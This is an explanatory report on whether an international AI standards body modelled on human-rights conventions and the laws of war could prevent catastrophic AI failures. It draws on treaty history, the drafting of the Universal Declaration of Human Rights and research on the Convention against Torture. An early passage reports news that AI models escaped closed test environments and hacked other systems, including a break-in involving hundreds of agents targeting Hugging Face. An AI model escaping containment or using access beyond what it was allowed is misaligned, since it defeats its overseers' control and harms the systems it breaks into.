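# Could an international AI standards body, modelled on human-rights conventions and the laws of war, prevent catastrophic failures?

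## What is proposed, and how treaties and standards bodies work

An international artificial intelligence (AI) standards body would be an organisation through which states agree on safety requirements for AI. It might also test, inspect or certify AI systems against those requirements. In 2026 several governments and the UN Secretary-General called for such a body to cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some advocates want to model it on human-rights conventions and the laws of war, because states that agreed on little else accepted those treaties. Wide acceptance does not guarantee prevention, because a state can break a rule it has signed, and the danger can come from a state that never joined even if every member complies.

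Under a human-rights convention, states promise each other to treat the people under their own power in certain ways, so a government that breaks the promise mostly harms its own residents. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, require enemies to spare each other's wounded, prisoners and civilians, and each side may have people of its own under the other's control.

### Three routes to catastrophe

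In this report, "catastrophic failure" means harm on the scale of mass death, or a lasting loss of human control, caused by an AI system's own behaviour, its misuse or its military use.

AI systems have already caused harm on a small scale through their own behaviour. Egan (2026) reported for CNN, in *Godfather of AI*, that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, had disclosed in July 2026 that their models escaped closed test environments and hacked into other systems. Clubic's *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?* reports that nearly 700 OpenAI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) took part in one of these break-ins, which targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People could still switch the agents off, and the break-in was not a catastrophe. It would be loss of control if people could no longer correct or stop a system that behaved this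 way.

In misuse, the system does what its user wants, and the danger comes from the user. The clearest example would be a group using a model to design and release a deadly virus.

Military use of AI can go wrong by accident or by intention. Autonomous weapons pick and attack targets without a human decision. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, worries that one will mistake a surrendering soldier for one who is still fighting (WGCU, *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, 2026). One such error kills a few people. A catastrophe would require the same flaw in thousands of weapons or a deliberate order, such as WGCU's example of a drone swarm instructed to kill everyone who speaks a certain language.

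A rule that prevents one kind of catastrophic failure may not prevent others. For example, inspectors who check how a company tests its models before release would learn nothing about how an army programs its drones.

### Who has drawn the analogy

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has compared AI rules to weapons treaties several times. In 2023 he suggested that an agreement like the Chemical Weapons Convention might be a good first step against AI weapons (Fortune, 2023). In May 2024 he told the BBC that military AI might need something like the Geneva Conventions, but that he did not expect it "until after very nasty things have happened" (The Namibian, *We'll need universal basic income*). An opinion article in Kyiv Post describes a later interview in which he pointed to chemical warfare, where rules came after the disasters of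 the First World War. He feared that states would again wait for a catastrophe before acting on AI.

The history mostly supports him. States adopted the Geneva Protocol against gas and germ warfare in 1925, after armies had used gas on a large scale in the First World War, and the present four Geneva Conventions in 1949, after the Second World War. There is at least one exception. In 1995 states agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army regularly used them, though armies probably gave up little by agreeing.

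A treaty that follows a disaster can only prevent the next one. Clubic reports that in late 2026 Hinton predicted an AI "Chernobyl" that year or the next, meaning an attack by an AI on the electricity grid or a week's paralysis of the financial system. NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon* quotes him as adding that the world could recover from it, and that it might make leaders take notice. That hope depends on a disaster large enough to alarm leaders but small enough to recover from, because after a lasting loss of control there would be no later chance to write the rules.

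Hinton's Geneva comparison concerns armies. For frontier models, he prefers the precedent of the American drug regulator. Before releasing a model, a company would have to show an independent authority, with solid statistics, that the model does more good than harm. Clubic reports that he also backs a plan by Finland and 32 other countries for compulsory tests under common standards. Extending the Geneva comparison to AI companies therefore requires an argument that Hinton does not make.

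The comparison is older than the present wave of AI. In February 2017 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" against cyber-attacks by states. Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017) argues that the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in war, but that states had begun to attack civilians through their computers in peacetime. Governments would promise not to attack private companies or critical infrastructure, and to report software flaws to the makers instead of keeping them for later use. An independent organisation of technical experts would investigate attacks and publish the evidence of which state was responsible. Smith compared this organisation to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, though he cautioned that no analogy was perfect. Technology companies would have a role like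 the Red Cross's, defending customers everywhere and helping no government to attack. Microsoft reported that Smith took the idea to the United Nations that November, but states have not adopted such a convention.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and consent comes in stages. The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, illustrates most of these stages.

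Treaties begin with negotiation, and the voting rule shapes the result. Under a consensus rule, any one state can block a decision. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on particularly harmful weapons that 128 countries have ratified, uses this rule. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) points out that any deal there will probably go no further than the most reluctant states will accept. In the 1990s, governments that had lost patience with this procedure negotiated the Ottawa Convention separately. It completely bans landmines, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined.

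States then sign the treaty. By signing, a state declares that it intends to join, and until it decides whether to ratify, it must not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It becomes legally bound by the full treaty only when it ratifies. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, which is one reason the country often signs treaties without ratifying them. A state that missed the signing can join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification.

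A state joining a treaty may attach a reservation, a declaration that it will not be bound by a particular part. Members of the same treaty can therefore have different obligations. The law of treaties prohibits reservations that contradict a treaty's purpose, but usually leaves it to the other members to object. Negotiators can also forbid all reservations, as they did in the Ottawa landmine treaty, but some states may then refuse to join.

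A treaty does not fully bind the states that ratify it until it enters into force, and its text sets the condition for that. The Ottawa Convention needed 40 ratifications, from any states, and took effect in March 1999. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 instead requires ratification by all 44 states on a list of those with nuclear technology, and it is still not in force. An AI treaty that required only a set number of ratifications could enter into force without the countries that build frontier models, while one that required all of those countries to ratify would give each of them a veto.

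Finally, members can usually leave a treaty. Under the Ottawa Convention, which bans landmines, a state must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, it must wait until the war ends. The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* mentions recent European withdrawals from the convention over Russian threats. Russia had never joined, so it had not breached the convention. The states left because they no longer wanted to go without a weapon that a dangerous neighbour had kept.

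All these duties fall on governments, but private companies build most frontier models. An AI treaty would bind a company only through a member state's laws, which that state would have to pass and enforce.

### Conventions, protocols, soft law and standards

States can agree in stages, starting with a framework convention that sets principles and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed its members to little beyond research and cooperation. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set dated limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Each protocol is a separate treaty, so a state that has ratified the convention is not bound by a protocol until it accepts that too. The ban on blinding lasers is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the Kyiv Post article calls for an AI protocol to the Geneva Conventions.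 This method brings many states in early, but it also lets them accept the principles without ever taking on the detailed duties.

Soft law consists of agreed texts, such as declarations and recommendations, that are not legally binding. Smith's proposal started from two examples from 2015. In July, experts from 20 governments recommended that states not damage each other's critical infrastructure by digital means, and in September the United States and China each pledged not to conduct or support the cyber-theft of intellectual property. Such texts need no ratification, so governments can agree on them quickly. Governments can also drop them just as quickly, which is why Smith wanted to turn the norms into a treaty.

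A technical standard specifies what to measure, how to measure it, and what result counts as a pass. A treaty might oblige states to keep frontier models "safe" but leave each government to judge what that means. A standard could list the dangerous abilities that a developer must test for, describe how to run the tests, and set a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which extra duties begin. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has argued that standards can turn broad commitments on AI safety into practical requirements.

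How binding a standard is depends on the law or agreement behind it. The International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies, publishes voluntary standards, which become compulsory only where a law or contract requires them. The International Civil Aviation Organization was created by a 1944 treaty. Its member states must follow its standards or notify it of where they differ, and it audits how well they supervise their airlines. Companies can also set standards without states. *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, a comment in the Michigan Journal of International Law, judged Smith's pact among companies the part of his plan most likely to succeed, because the private sector can adopt standards for itself faster than states can agree. But a company can also drop a standard that only it has imposed. "AI standards body" could describe any of these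 arrangements, which differ greatly in what they could prevent.

### From a rule to a prevented harm

An international rule can prevent harm by way of five steps:

1. Agreement: states settle on a rule that covers the danger.
2. Membership: the states that matter for that danger join.
3. Compliance: they do what they promised, and make their companies and armed forces do it.
4. Detection: someone notices when they do not.
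5. Response: someone acts on the breach before the harm occurs.

Which states join an AI treaty matters more than how many. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker that the power to slow or stop AI development lies with a handful of companies and the few governments that host them. A treaty with 150 members but none of those governments would leave most of the danger in place.

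The rule works if states agree on it, the right ones join, and those members then either comply or have their breaches detected and answered in time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each step succeeds four times in five, independently of the others. The rule then prevents the harm in about 59 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × [0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8]). Perfect inspectors and an instant response would raise that only to 64 per cent, because neither can make up for a missing agreement or a missing member. In practice, the steps also affect one another. A state that expects to be caught is more likely to comply, and a state that dislikes inspectors is less likely to join.

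Rules sometimes influence states that never accepted them. The United States did not ratify the Ottawa Convention, yet over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles, according to WGCU. It is hard to say how much of that the treaty caused, and a state outside a treaty remains free to reverse its policy.

Response is the least developed step in Smith's plan. His expert body would have exposed the guilty state, and he relied on the prospect of exposure to deter attacks. That might be enough for a cyber-attack with limited damage, but it would be a weak response to the release of a dangerous model, because anyone can copy the files within hours and no government can recall the copies.

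### Values, interests and distrust

At least three separate obstacles can keep states from agreeing on AI, and a remedy for one may not address another. Commentators often group them together as differences between states.

Governments sometimes disagree about what is right because their values differ. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require that its output uphold "core socialist values"; a similar American law would conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Inspections or payments would not settle that disagreement. A minimal standard can help, which is a narrow rule that parties accept for different reasons without settling their wider disagreements. For instance, a rule against helping people make biological weapons need not mention political speech.

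States' interests conflict when a rule would burden one more than another, even if they share the same morals. Hinton used to think that everything possible should be done to prevent lethal autonomous weapons. HotNews.ro's *Unul din „nașii AI” afirmă că războiul din Ucraina l-a făcut să* reports that in 2026 he called the matter more complicated, because Ukraine survives thanks to drones and it is very hard to argue that such a country should refuse them. He could dislike the weapons as much as before and still recognise that a ban would harm a country under invasion. The remedy for this kind of conflict is to change the bargain through exemptions, compensation or security guarantees.

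Distrust can block a deal that every party wants. Suppose the United States and China would both prefer that neither train models beyond some capability threshold without agreed safeguards. Each might still refuse to promise this because it fears the other would carry on in a data centre closed to outsiders. The remedy is verification, which means that others check, through inspection, monitoring or data, that a party does what it promised. If every government could see into every data centre, this obstacle would largely disappear. Verification would not make a government willing to give up something it wants, however, and Ukraine, for example, would still want its drones.

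Actual refusals tend to mix values, interests and distrust. Clubic reports that President Trump rejects any "globalist" system of AI control for fear that rules would slow the United States in its race with China. The objection to a globalist system sounds like one of values, about who may govern Americans, while the wish to stay ahead is an interest. Distrust is also involved if part of the fear is that China would sign the same rules and ignore them. Inspectors could ease that distrust, but they would not persuade a government that wants to win the race whether or not its rival cheats.

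## The Universal Declaration of Human Rights: agreement without shared values

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the best-known case of governments agreeing on a text despite very different values. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 December 1948 as a resolution, so it is soft law. Its thirty articles range from a ban on torture to a right to paid holidays.

### Two years of drafting

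In 1945 some delegations wanted a bill of rights in the UN Charter itself, but the founding conference had no time to write one. The following year the UN's Economic and Social Council gave the task to a Commission on Human Rights, which had 18 member states and was chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt. Cançado Trindade recounts in *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* that the drafters disagreed from the start about whether to write a declaration or a convention with legal duties. The Commission decided to write both, along with measures to put them into practice, but by June 1948 it had finished only the declaration.

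The draft then went to the General Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with social and humanitarian questions and included every UN member. Delegates spent 81 meetings on it and submitted 168 formal proposals for amendments. The full Assembly approved the declaration by 48 votes to none, with 8 abstentions and Honduras and Yemen not voting, according to the roll call in the United Nations' *International Bill of Human Rights* (1948).

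Delegates from outside the West changed some of the wording. Malay Mail (2023) credits Hansa Mehta of India with replacing "All men" with "All human beings" in the first article.

### Leaving out God and nature

Article 1 of the Commission's draft said that all human beings are born free and equal, and that they are endowed by nature with reason and conscience. The United Nations' *Recapitulation of amendments to article 1 of the draft Declaration* (1948) shows that Brazil wanted the second sentence to open with the words "Created in the image and likeness of God". Belgium's delegate found the phrase "by nature" ambiguous and proposed deleting it before it led to a long philosophical argument. Cuba's delegate did not want the phrase to imply that reason came from nature rather than God.

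Peng Chun Chang, a scholar and playwright who represented China, backed the deletion. His argument is in the official record of the debate, the United Nations' *Ninety-Sixth Meeting* (1948). He argued that removing the phrase would avoid a theological question, which had no place in a declaration meant for everyone. He did not doubt that most member states would vote for the Declaration, but on human rights he thought they should not forget the majority of people. The Chinese made up a large part of humanity, he said, and their ideals, which included good manners, propriety and consideration for others, differed from those of the Christian West. Chang would not ask the committee to write these ideals into the Declaration, and he hoped his colleagues would show the same restraint and withdraw their metaphysical amendments.

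Under the offer, each side would keep its own foundations out of the text but remain free to read them into it. *The Origin of Human Rights*, a student history site, quotes Chang as saying at a later meeting that believers could still find the idea of God in the article's opening, while people with other ideas could accept it as well. Time reported that Brazil withdrew its proposal after objections from the Soviet Union, Britain, China and India. The final article mentions reason and conscience but not where they come from, and Brazil voted for the Declaration.

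Chang also wanted to delete "born" from "born free and equal", because it reminded him of Rousseau's theory that man is naturally good, but the word stayed. The phrase "reason and conscience" is not free of philosophy either. But the compromise held, probably because nobody's conduct depended on the words left out. A government would have had the same duties whether human dignity came from God, from nature or from neither.

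### Why eight states abstained

The abstainers were the Soviet Union, Byelorussia, Ukraine, Czechoslovakia, Poland, Yugoslavia, South Africa and Saudi Arabia. Most of their objections concerned what states would have to do, so leaving out any account of why people have rights would not have persuaded them.

The communist governments complained that the Declaration listed rights without guaranteeing them. Poland's delegate, Juliusz Katz-Suchy, called it a statement of principles that no government would have to carry out, according to the United Nations' *Hundred and Eighty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1948). He and the Byelorussian delegate also wanted explicit measures against fascism, and the Byelorussian added that the articles on information and movement did not allow limits that a state might find necessary. Yugoslavia's delegate told the Assembly that the text treated people as isolated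 individuals and failed to protect national minorities, as the United Nations' *Hundred and Eighty-Third Plenary Meeting* (1948) records.

South Africa's objection was the opposite of Poland's. Its delegate expected others to treat the Declaration as the official definition of the rights that the Charter mentions but does not define. He feared that states that voted for it would then have much the same duties as if they had signed a convention, but more loosely worded, and that the Assembly could condemn matters that had so far been a state's own business. He singled out the right to employment as a promise that few governments could keep. He also claimed that South African law gave everyone the fundamental freedoms regardless of race, in the year his government began to introduce apartheid. EBSCO, a reference publisher, says South Africa actually abstained because of the provisions on racial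 discrimination.

His legal forecast was good. Cançado Trindade, a former president of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, wrote in 2008 that lawyers now widely accept the Declaration as an authoritative interpretation of the Charter. A non-binding text can gain legal force over time, and a government that expects this has a reason to withhold its vote.

Malay Mail reports that Saudi Arabia rejected the equality of men and women and the right to change one's religion. The right to change religion caused disputes for decades afterwards.

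### The philosophers' inquiry

While the Commission was drafting the Declaration, the UN's cultural organisation, UNESCO, sent a questionnaire about the philosophical basis of human rights to thinkers and public figures around the world. In 1949 it published a selection of the answers with an introduction by Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher. Maritain wrote that at a UNESCO meeting, someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. Those champions replied that they agreed about the rights, on condition that no one asked them why.

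Later writers used the inquiry as proof that all cultures share the principles behind human rights. The anthropologist Mark Goodale went through the archives for *Letters to the Contrary* and found much weaker evidence. UNESCO had published 30 answers, and he located 22 more. One further essay in the 1949 volume, on Soviet conceptions of rights, was a paid commission. Several people had refused to answer, among them Morris Ernst, a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, who thought the time for general resolutions about liberty was over. Most of the published answers came from Europeans and North Americans. Goodale concludes that the inquiry cannot plausibly be treated as proof of universality.

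UNESCO's inquiry also did little to shape the Declaration. UNESCO sent a report on its findings to the Commission in August 1947, but the Commission decided not to circulate it to governments. Goodale explains that historians rediscovered the inquiry in the late 1990s, when critics were attacking human rights as a Western invention and a worldwide survey seemed the perfect answer.

This weakens Maritain's story as evidence that the whole world agreed. It matters less for his point about how people with opposed beliefs can agree, because the Third Committee's records show that Chang and the Belgian delegate proposed that method to governments.

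### Three accounts of how such agreement works

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, named this method in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People who cannot agree on a general theory often agree on a particular result or a modest rule, and stay silent about the theory. A Catholic and a Marxist can both vote to ban torture without discussing the soul or the class struggle. Sunstein argues that this silence saves time, spares the losing side a defeat on its deepest beliefs, and lets people change their minds later without abandoning the rule.

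He also noticed the reverse, where people agree on an abstract principle but not on the cases it covers. Two governments may both support free expression while one of them jails newspaper editors. An inspector can still look for torture if states leave out their reason for banning it, but not if they leave out what counts as torture. Similarly, states could leave out their reasons for an AI standard, but the standards body would have to specify what counts as passing a test.

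In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls described an "overlapping consensus", in which each group supports the same principles of justice for moral reasons drawn from its own religion or philosophy. He contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only while the balance of power makes fighting unattractive. A group in an overlapping consensus should keep to the shared principles even after it becomes strong enough to abandon them. Rawls was writing about citizens of a constitutional democracy, however, not governments. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which covers relations between peoples, he defended a much shorter list of human rights than the Declaration contains, and treated some of its other articles as liberal aspirations.

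Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, applied Rawls's idea directly to human rights in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999). He separated the norms people follow from the legal forms that express them and the beliefs that justify them. Western law gives individuals rights they can claim in court or choose to waive. Another society might protect people from the same abuses through a different legal form, and Taylor thought reformist Buddhists in Thailand could reach similar norms from the duty of non-violence. He expected agreement on norms to come first. Sunstein regards that as a reasonable place to stop, but Taylor thought each side would then have to learn why the other believed in the norms, because partners who regard each other's reasons with contempt will soon quarrel about what the norms require.

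The 1948 debates contain some evidence for the first two accounts. Chang's compromise was an incompletely theorised agreement almost exactly as Sunstein describes it. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrullah Khan, did what Rawls had in mind when he defended religious freedom by appealing to the Koran, which leaves each person free to believe or disbelieve. The mutual learning Taylor describes takes longer than one UN session, so the debates could not show it.

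Another, less flattering explanation is that governments agreed to the Declaration because it placed no legal duties on them. The voting record alone doesn't show how far this explains the agreement, but it becomes easier to judge once the same rights are legally binding.

### "Western values" and "Asian values"

The American Anthropological Association objected to a universal declaration in its *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), before the declaration was adopted. Melville Herskovits wrote the statement, and Goodale found letters showing that he had first sent a version of it to UNESCO for the inquiry. The statement argued that people acquire their values from their own culture and that science has no way to rank one culture above another. It concluded that a list of rights drawn from the values of Western Europe and America could not apply to all of humanity.

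Julian Steward, another American anthropologist, replied the next year that this reasoning contradicted itself. Herskovits had made an exception for oppressive governments, whose people might appeal to deeper values in their own culture. Steward thought anthropologists could not tolerate every culture and also condemn some, at least not in the name of science. The Association later changed its position and in 1999 adopted a declaration supporting human rights.

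A more damaging fact is that most of Africa had no vote. The UN had 58 members in 1948, and only four were African: Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa. European empires ruled most of the rest of the continent. Supporters of the Declaration can answer that later generations accepted it for themselves. In 1966, after decolonisation had doubled the UN's membership, the Assembly adopted two binding treaties based on the Declaration, and no state voted against them.

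The dispute returned in the 1990s, this time with governments on the relativist side. Asian states met in Bangkok in the spring of 1993, before a world conference on human rights in Vienna. In the Bangkok Declaration, they accepted that human rights are universal but asked others to bear in mind "national and regional particularities" and each country's history, culture and religion. They also objected to foreign interference and to donors tying aid to human rights. Bilahari Kausikan, a Singaporean diplomat, argued that a people's historical experience shapes the extent of its rights. According to Goodale, Aryeh Neier, a founder of Human Rights Watch, saw this as a sophisticated defence of authoritarian rule.

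The economist Amartya Sen questioned whether there were any "Asian values" to defend. Asia contains most of humanity and several of its great traditions, and he found arguments for tolerance in Indian rulers such as Ashoka and Akbar. A government that speaks for its culture may be silencing some of its own members. Asian human-rights groups, meeting separately in Bangkok that spring, had endorsed universal rights with fewer qualifications than their governments did.

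In Vienna that June, 171 states settled the matter by putting both positions into one paragraph. They declared all human rights universal, repeated the words about national and regional particularities, and added that every state must protect all rights whatever its political or cultural system. Each side could then cite the clause it preferred. In 2011, Saudi Arabia cited the clause on particularities at the UN Human Rights Council to oppose a resolution on sexual orientation. In the translation published by Sexuality Policy Watch, its delegate invoked Vienna as authority for taking religion and culture into account.

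### When the rights became binding

The convention that the Commission had postponed took another eighteen years. In 1950 the General Assembly asked for a single treaty, or "covenant", covering civil, political, economic and social rights. In 1952 it decided on two instead, mainly because Western governments wanted them. They argued that a court can order a government to release a prisoner, but not to house everyone when it lacks the money. Communist governments suspected that the split would demote the rights they cared about most. Cançado Trindade attributes the split to the ideological divisions of the 1950s.

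The Assembly adopted both covenants in December 1966, and they entered into force in 1976. Members of the covenant on civil and political rights must respect those rights from the day it binds them, while members of the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights promise to take steps towards fulfilling those rights as far as their resources allow.

The two largest powers in AI have each ratified only one of the two covenants. The United States signed both in 1977 and ratified the civil and political one in 1992. China signed both in the late 1990s and ratified the economic and social one in 2001. These choices fit what each government says it believes, but values are not the whole explanation. Free elections would threaten the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power, and the two-thirds rule in the American Senate makes any treaty hard to ratify. Both governments also limited their commitments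 under the covenant they ratified. The United States made a reservation to keep the death penalty for crimes committed by minors, which its Supreme Court abolished in 2005, and China made one on the right to form trade unions.

They are unusual, however, since each covenant has more than 170 members and most states belong to both. South Africa and the successors of all six communist states that abstained in 1948 have joined both, while Saudi Arabia has joined neither. This is evidence against the idea that states accepted the Declaration only because it required nothing of them. But governments may also ratify a treaty without meaning to keep it, and the record of the Convention against Torture is a more direct test of that.

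### One right, opposite readings

Diplomats often assume that vague wording secures agreement and leaves the real dispute to whoever interprets the text later. The right to change one's religion is a test case for this assumption, because its wording became vaguer as the disagreement continued.

The Declaration of 1948 protects the freedom "to change his religion or belief". The United Nations' *Cent vingt-huitième séance* (1948) records that Saudi Arabia demanded a separate roll-call vote on those words and lost. Pakistan's delegate, Zafrullah Khan, supported them. He told the Assembly that Islam tried to win converts and granted other religions the same right, though he criticised some Christian missionaries for acting politically. Egypt's delegate feared that the clause would encourage those missionaries, and he thought that people often converted for poor reasons, such as to get a divorce.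 He put his reservations on record but voted for the Declaration. The three governments all appealed to Islam but took different positions on a fairly clear sentence.

More was at stake when delegates had to write the right to change one's religion into a covenant. At a later debate, Saudi Arabia's delegate brought up Zafrullah Khan's personal beliefs. Pakistan's delegate answered that Khan had given the government's view in 1948 and that this view had not changed, according to the United Nations. In the end, delegates dropped the word "change". Brazil and the Philippines proposed to protect the freedom "to have" a religion of one's choice, Britain added "or to adopt", and Saudi Arabia withdrew its own amendment.

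The new wording gained support, but states have read it in opposite ways. In 1993 the Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the covenant, concluded that the freedom to adopt a religion necessarily includes the freedom to replace one's current religion. Iran ratified the covenant without reservations in 1975, but in 2010 an Iranian court sentenced Youcef Nadarkhani, a Christian pastor, to death for leaving Islam. Another court acquitted him of that charge two years later. The Maldives, whose constitution requires citizens to be Muslim, attached a reservation to the article. Pakistan did the same when it ratified in 2010, despite its stand in 1948, but withdrew the reservation the next year after many European governments objected. The Committee can criticise a government's reading but cannot correct it, because its interpretations do not bind states.

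Vague wording did not even secure the support its drafters most wanted. Saudi Arabia accepted the weaker wording and then stayed out of the covenant. South Africa said it abstained in 1948 partly because critics could stretch the loose wording to cover almost anything. The majority that year also refused to use vague words to win Soviet votes. In a speech that Speaking While Female reproduces, Eleanor Roosevelt rejected the Soviet terms "democratic" and "fascism" because each side would interpret them in its own way. Chang, who had done much to keep God and nature out of article 1, told the Assembly on the day of the vote that ambiguous terms were a common cause of disagreement, and asked for precise ones.

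Delegates nevertheless kept weakening the religious clause. When the Third Committee discussed a declaration on religious intolerance in the 1970s, the right to change religion was again in doubt. According to the United Nations record, the Dutch delegate expressed surprise at how completely Saudi Arabia and the communist states agreed. A theocratic monarchy and several officially atheist governments had taken the same position for different reasons. The declaration that the Assembly adopted in 1981 protects only the freedom "to have" a religion, though a separate article preserves whatever rights the Universal Declaration had already granted.

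## The Convention against Torture: whether human-rights treaties change conduct

The Convention against Torture turns the Universal Declaration's one-sentence ban on torture into legal duties. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 December 1984, and it took effect in June 1987. Researchers have since tried to measure whether governments that join it torture less.

### What members promise

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture* defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering inflicted intentionally for a purpose, such as to get a confession, punish or intimidate. It counts as torture only if a public official inflicts it, orders it or at least acquiesces in it. The definition excludes pain that comes only from lawful punishment. REDRESS's *Training Module 02 The UN Convention Against Torture* (2024) explains that negligence is not torture, but a failure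 to act can be, for instance if a prison leaves people without food or water for a long time.

The convention bans torture without exception, even in war or another emergency, or on a superior's orders. Each member must make torture a crime, train its police and prison staff, and compensate victims. If a suspected torturer is on its territory, it must prosecute or extradite him, wherever the torture took place. Augusto Pinochet, Chile's dictator, ratified the convention in 1988. Ten years later British police arrested him in London at the request of a Spanish judge, and Britain's highest court ruled that he could face extradition for torture. The British government sent him home in 2000 because of his health.

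The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) counts 176 parties to the Convention against Torture as of 30 April 2026, including the United States and China.

### Who checks

Members must report every four years on how they carry out the convention, according to CTI, an initiative by governments that promotes it. The Committee against Torture, ten experts elected by the members, questions each government and publishes non-binding recommendations.

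The Committee can hear a complaint only if the accused government has agreed to such complaints in advance. Vreeland, in *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008), looked at 122 dictatorships that existed between 1984 and 1996. Thirty-eight ratified the convention, but only five accepted complaints from both individuals and other states. Neither the United States nor China allows individuals to complain.

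Governments seldom use the convention against each other. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this with trade, where each member makes concessions in exchange for the others' concessions. A government that breaks a trade rule hurts foreign exporters, but one that tortures its own citizens takes nothing from the other members. One exception is Belgium, which sued Senegal at the International Court of Justice for sheltering Hissène Habré, a former dictator of Chad, and won in 2012. A special court in Senegal convicted him four years later.

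An optional protocol of 2002 goes further by letting UN experts visit any place of detention in a member state without asking permission each time, and by requiring each member to set up inspectors of its own. More than 90 states have joined, but not the United States or China. Even states that have joined can obstruct visits. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* records that Australia ratified in 2017 with a declaration under the article that lets members postpone some of their duties. When the UN experts came in 2022, the state of New South Wales refused to let them into its prisons, and they abandoned the visit.

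### Why the effect is hard to measure

Comparing torture in member states with torture elsewhere can overstate the convention's effect, because states choose whether to join, and democracies that do not torture join at the highest rates. Those democracies might have behaved just as well without the convention.

Governments also hide torture, so nobody can count it directly. Researchers read the annual reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International and grade each country. Two widely used sets of grades rely on almost the same definition of torture and partly on the same reports, yet Vreeland calculated a correlation of only 0.67 between them, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The grades also measure only reported torture, so a government that opens its prisons to visitors may get a worse grade even if it treats prisoners no worse than before.

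### Members that tortured more

Oona Hathaway, an American legal scholar, published an influential early study, *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, in 2002. It covered 166 countries over nearly forty years and several kinds of abuse. For torture, she graded State Department reports on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratifying a treaty was often not associated with any improvement, and countries that had joined the Convention against Torture later had more torture than countries that had not. Hathaway warned that her analysis could not show whether the treaties caused this or some other factor led to both ratification and abuse.

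In 2005 Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui studied government repression in general, including killings and political imprisonment, from 1976 to 1999. They found that governments often ratified treaties for show, and that ratification sometimes went with more repression. But countries with closer ties to international campaign groups tended to treat people better. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui concluded that these groups could supply the enforcement the treaties lacked, because a government that has made a public promise is easier to embarrass.

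They also checked whether the State Department reported torture differently once a country had joined the convention, and found no change. That check would detect a sudden change in reporting when a country joined, but could miss a slow rise in the standards the department applied to all countries.

### Why a torturer would sign

Vreeland used two sets of grades for torture. On one set, no dictatorship without reported torture ratified the convention between 1985 and 1996, while those with occasional torture ratified at a rate of 3.4 per cent a year and those with frequent torture at 5.8 per cent.

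Vreeland's explanation starts with how dictators keep power. In a one-party state, people are often too frightened to oppose the government, so it seldom needs to carry out its threats. If a dictator allows several parties, the limits on opposition become unclear, some opponents go too far, and the police torture more of them. These parties can also press for concessions, and the dictator gives up little by signing a treaty.

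Vreeland tested the first half of this argument on Hathaway's grades for 109 dictatorships, allowing for civil war, population, trade and other factors. After a period with little torture, a dictatorship had a 7 per cent chance of high torture in a given year if it had no rival parties, and a 14 per cent chance if it did. In Cameroon, the average torture grade rose from 2.2 to 4.4 after Paul Biya's government legalised parties in 1992. Closed dictatorships may hide torture better, though Vreeland points out that torture only intimidates people who know about it. If he is right, party politics led these governments both to torture more and to sign the convention, and the convention did not make them more brutal.

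Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) argue in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* that a dictator signs because openly breaking the promise afterward shows opponents how far he will go to stay in power. Consistent with this, they found that authoritarian regimes that signed lasted longer and faced less opposition than those that did not.

A simpler theory is that Western governments reward signatures with aid. The Monkey Cage (2010), a political-science blog, reports that the political scientist Beth Simmons and others objected that Western states have little reason to reward such plainly insincere promises. According to MIT News, Simmons and Richard Nielsen later tested the theory and found no sign that ratifying states received more aid or trade in return.

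### Countries between dictatorship and democracy

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons argued that treaties help in countries moving between dictatorship and democracy, and that averaging over all countries hides this effect. People in these countries have both a reason to demand better treatment and some means of doing so. Stable democracies have little torture to stop, and stable dictatorships have no independent courts or free campaigners to stop it.

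Because states choose whether to join the convention, she used instrumental variables. This method predicts ratification from facts that should affect torture only through ratification, such as how difficult a country's own rules make it to ratify a treaty, and then tests whether predicted ratification goes with better conduct. She found that the convention reduced torture in countries that were neither stable democracies nor dictatorships, but found no clear effect in those two groups. The method fails if the chosen facts also affect torture directly. A country's legal tradition, for example, affects both how it ratifies treaties and how its courts treat prisoners.

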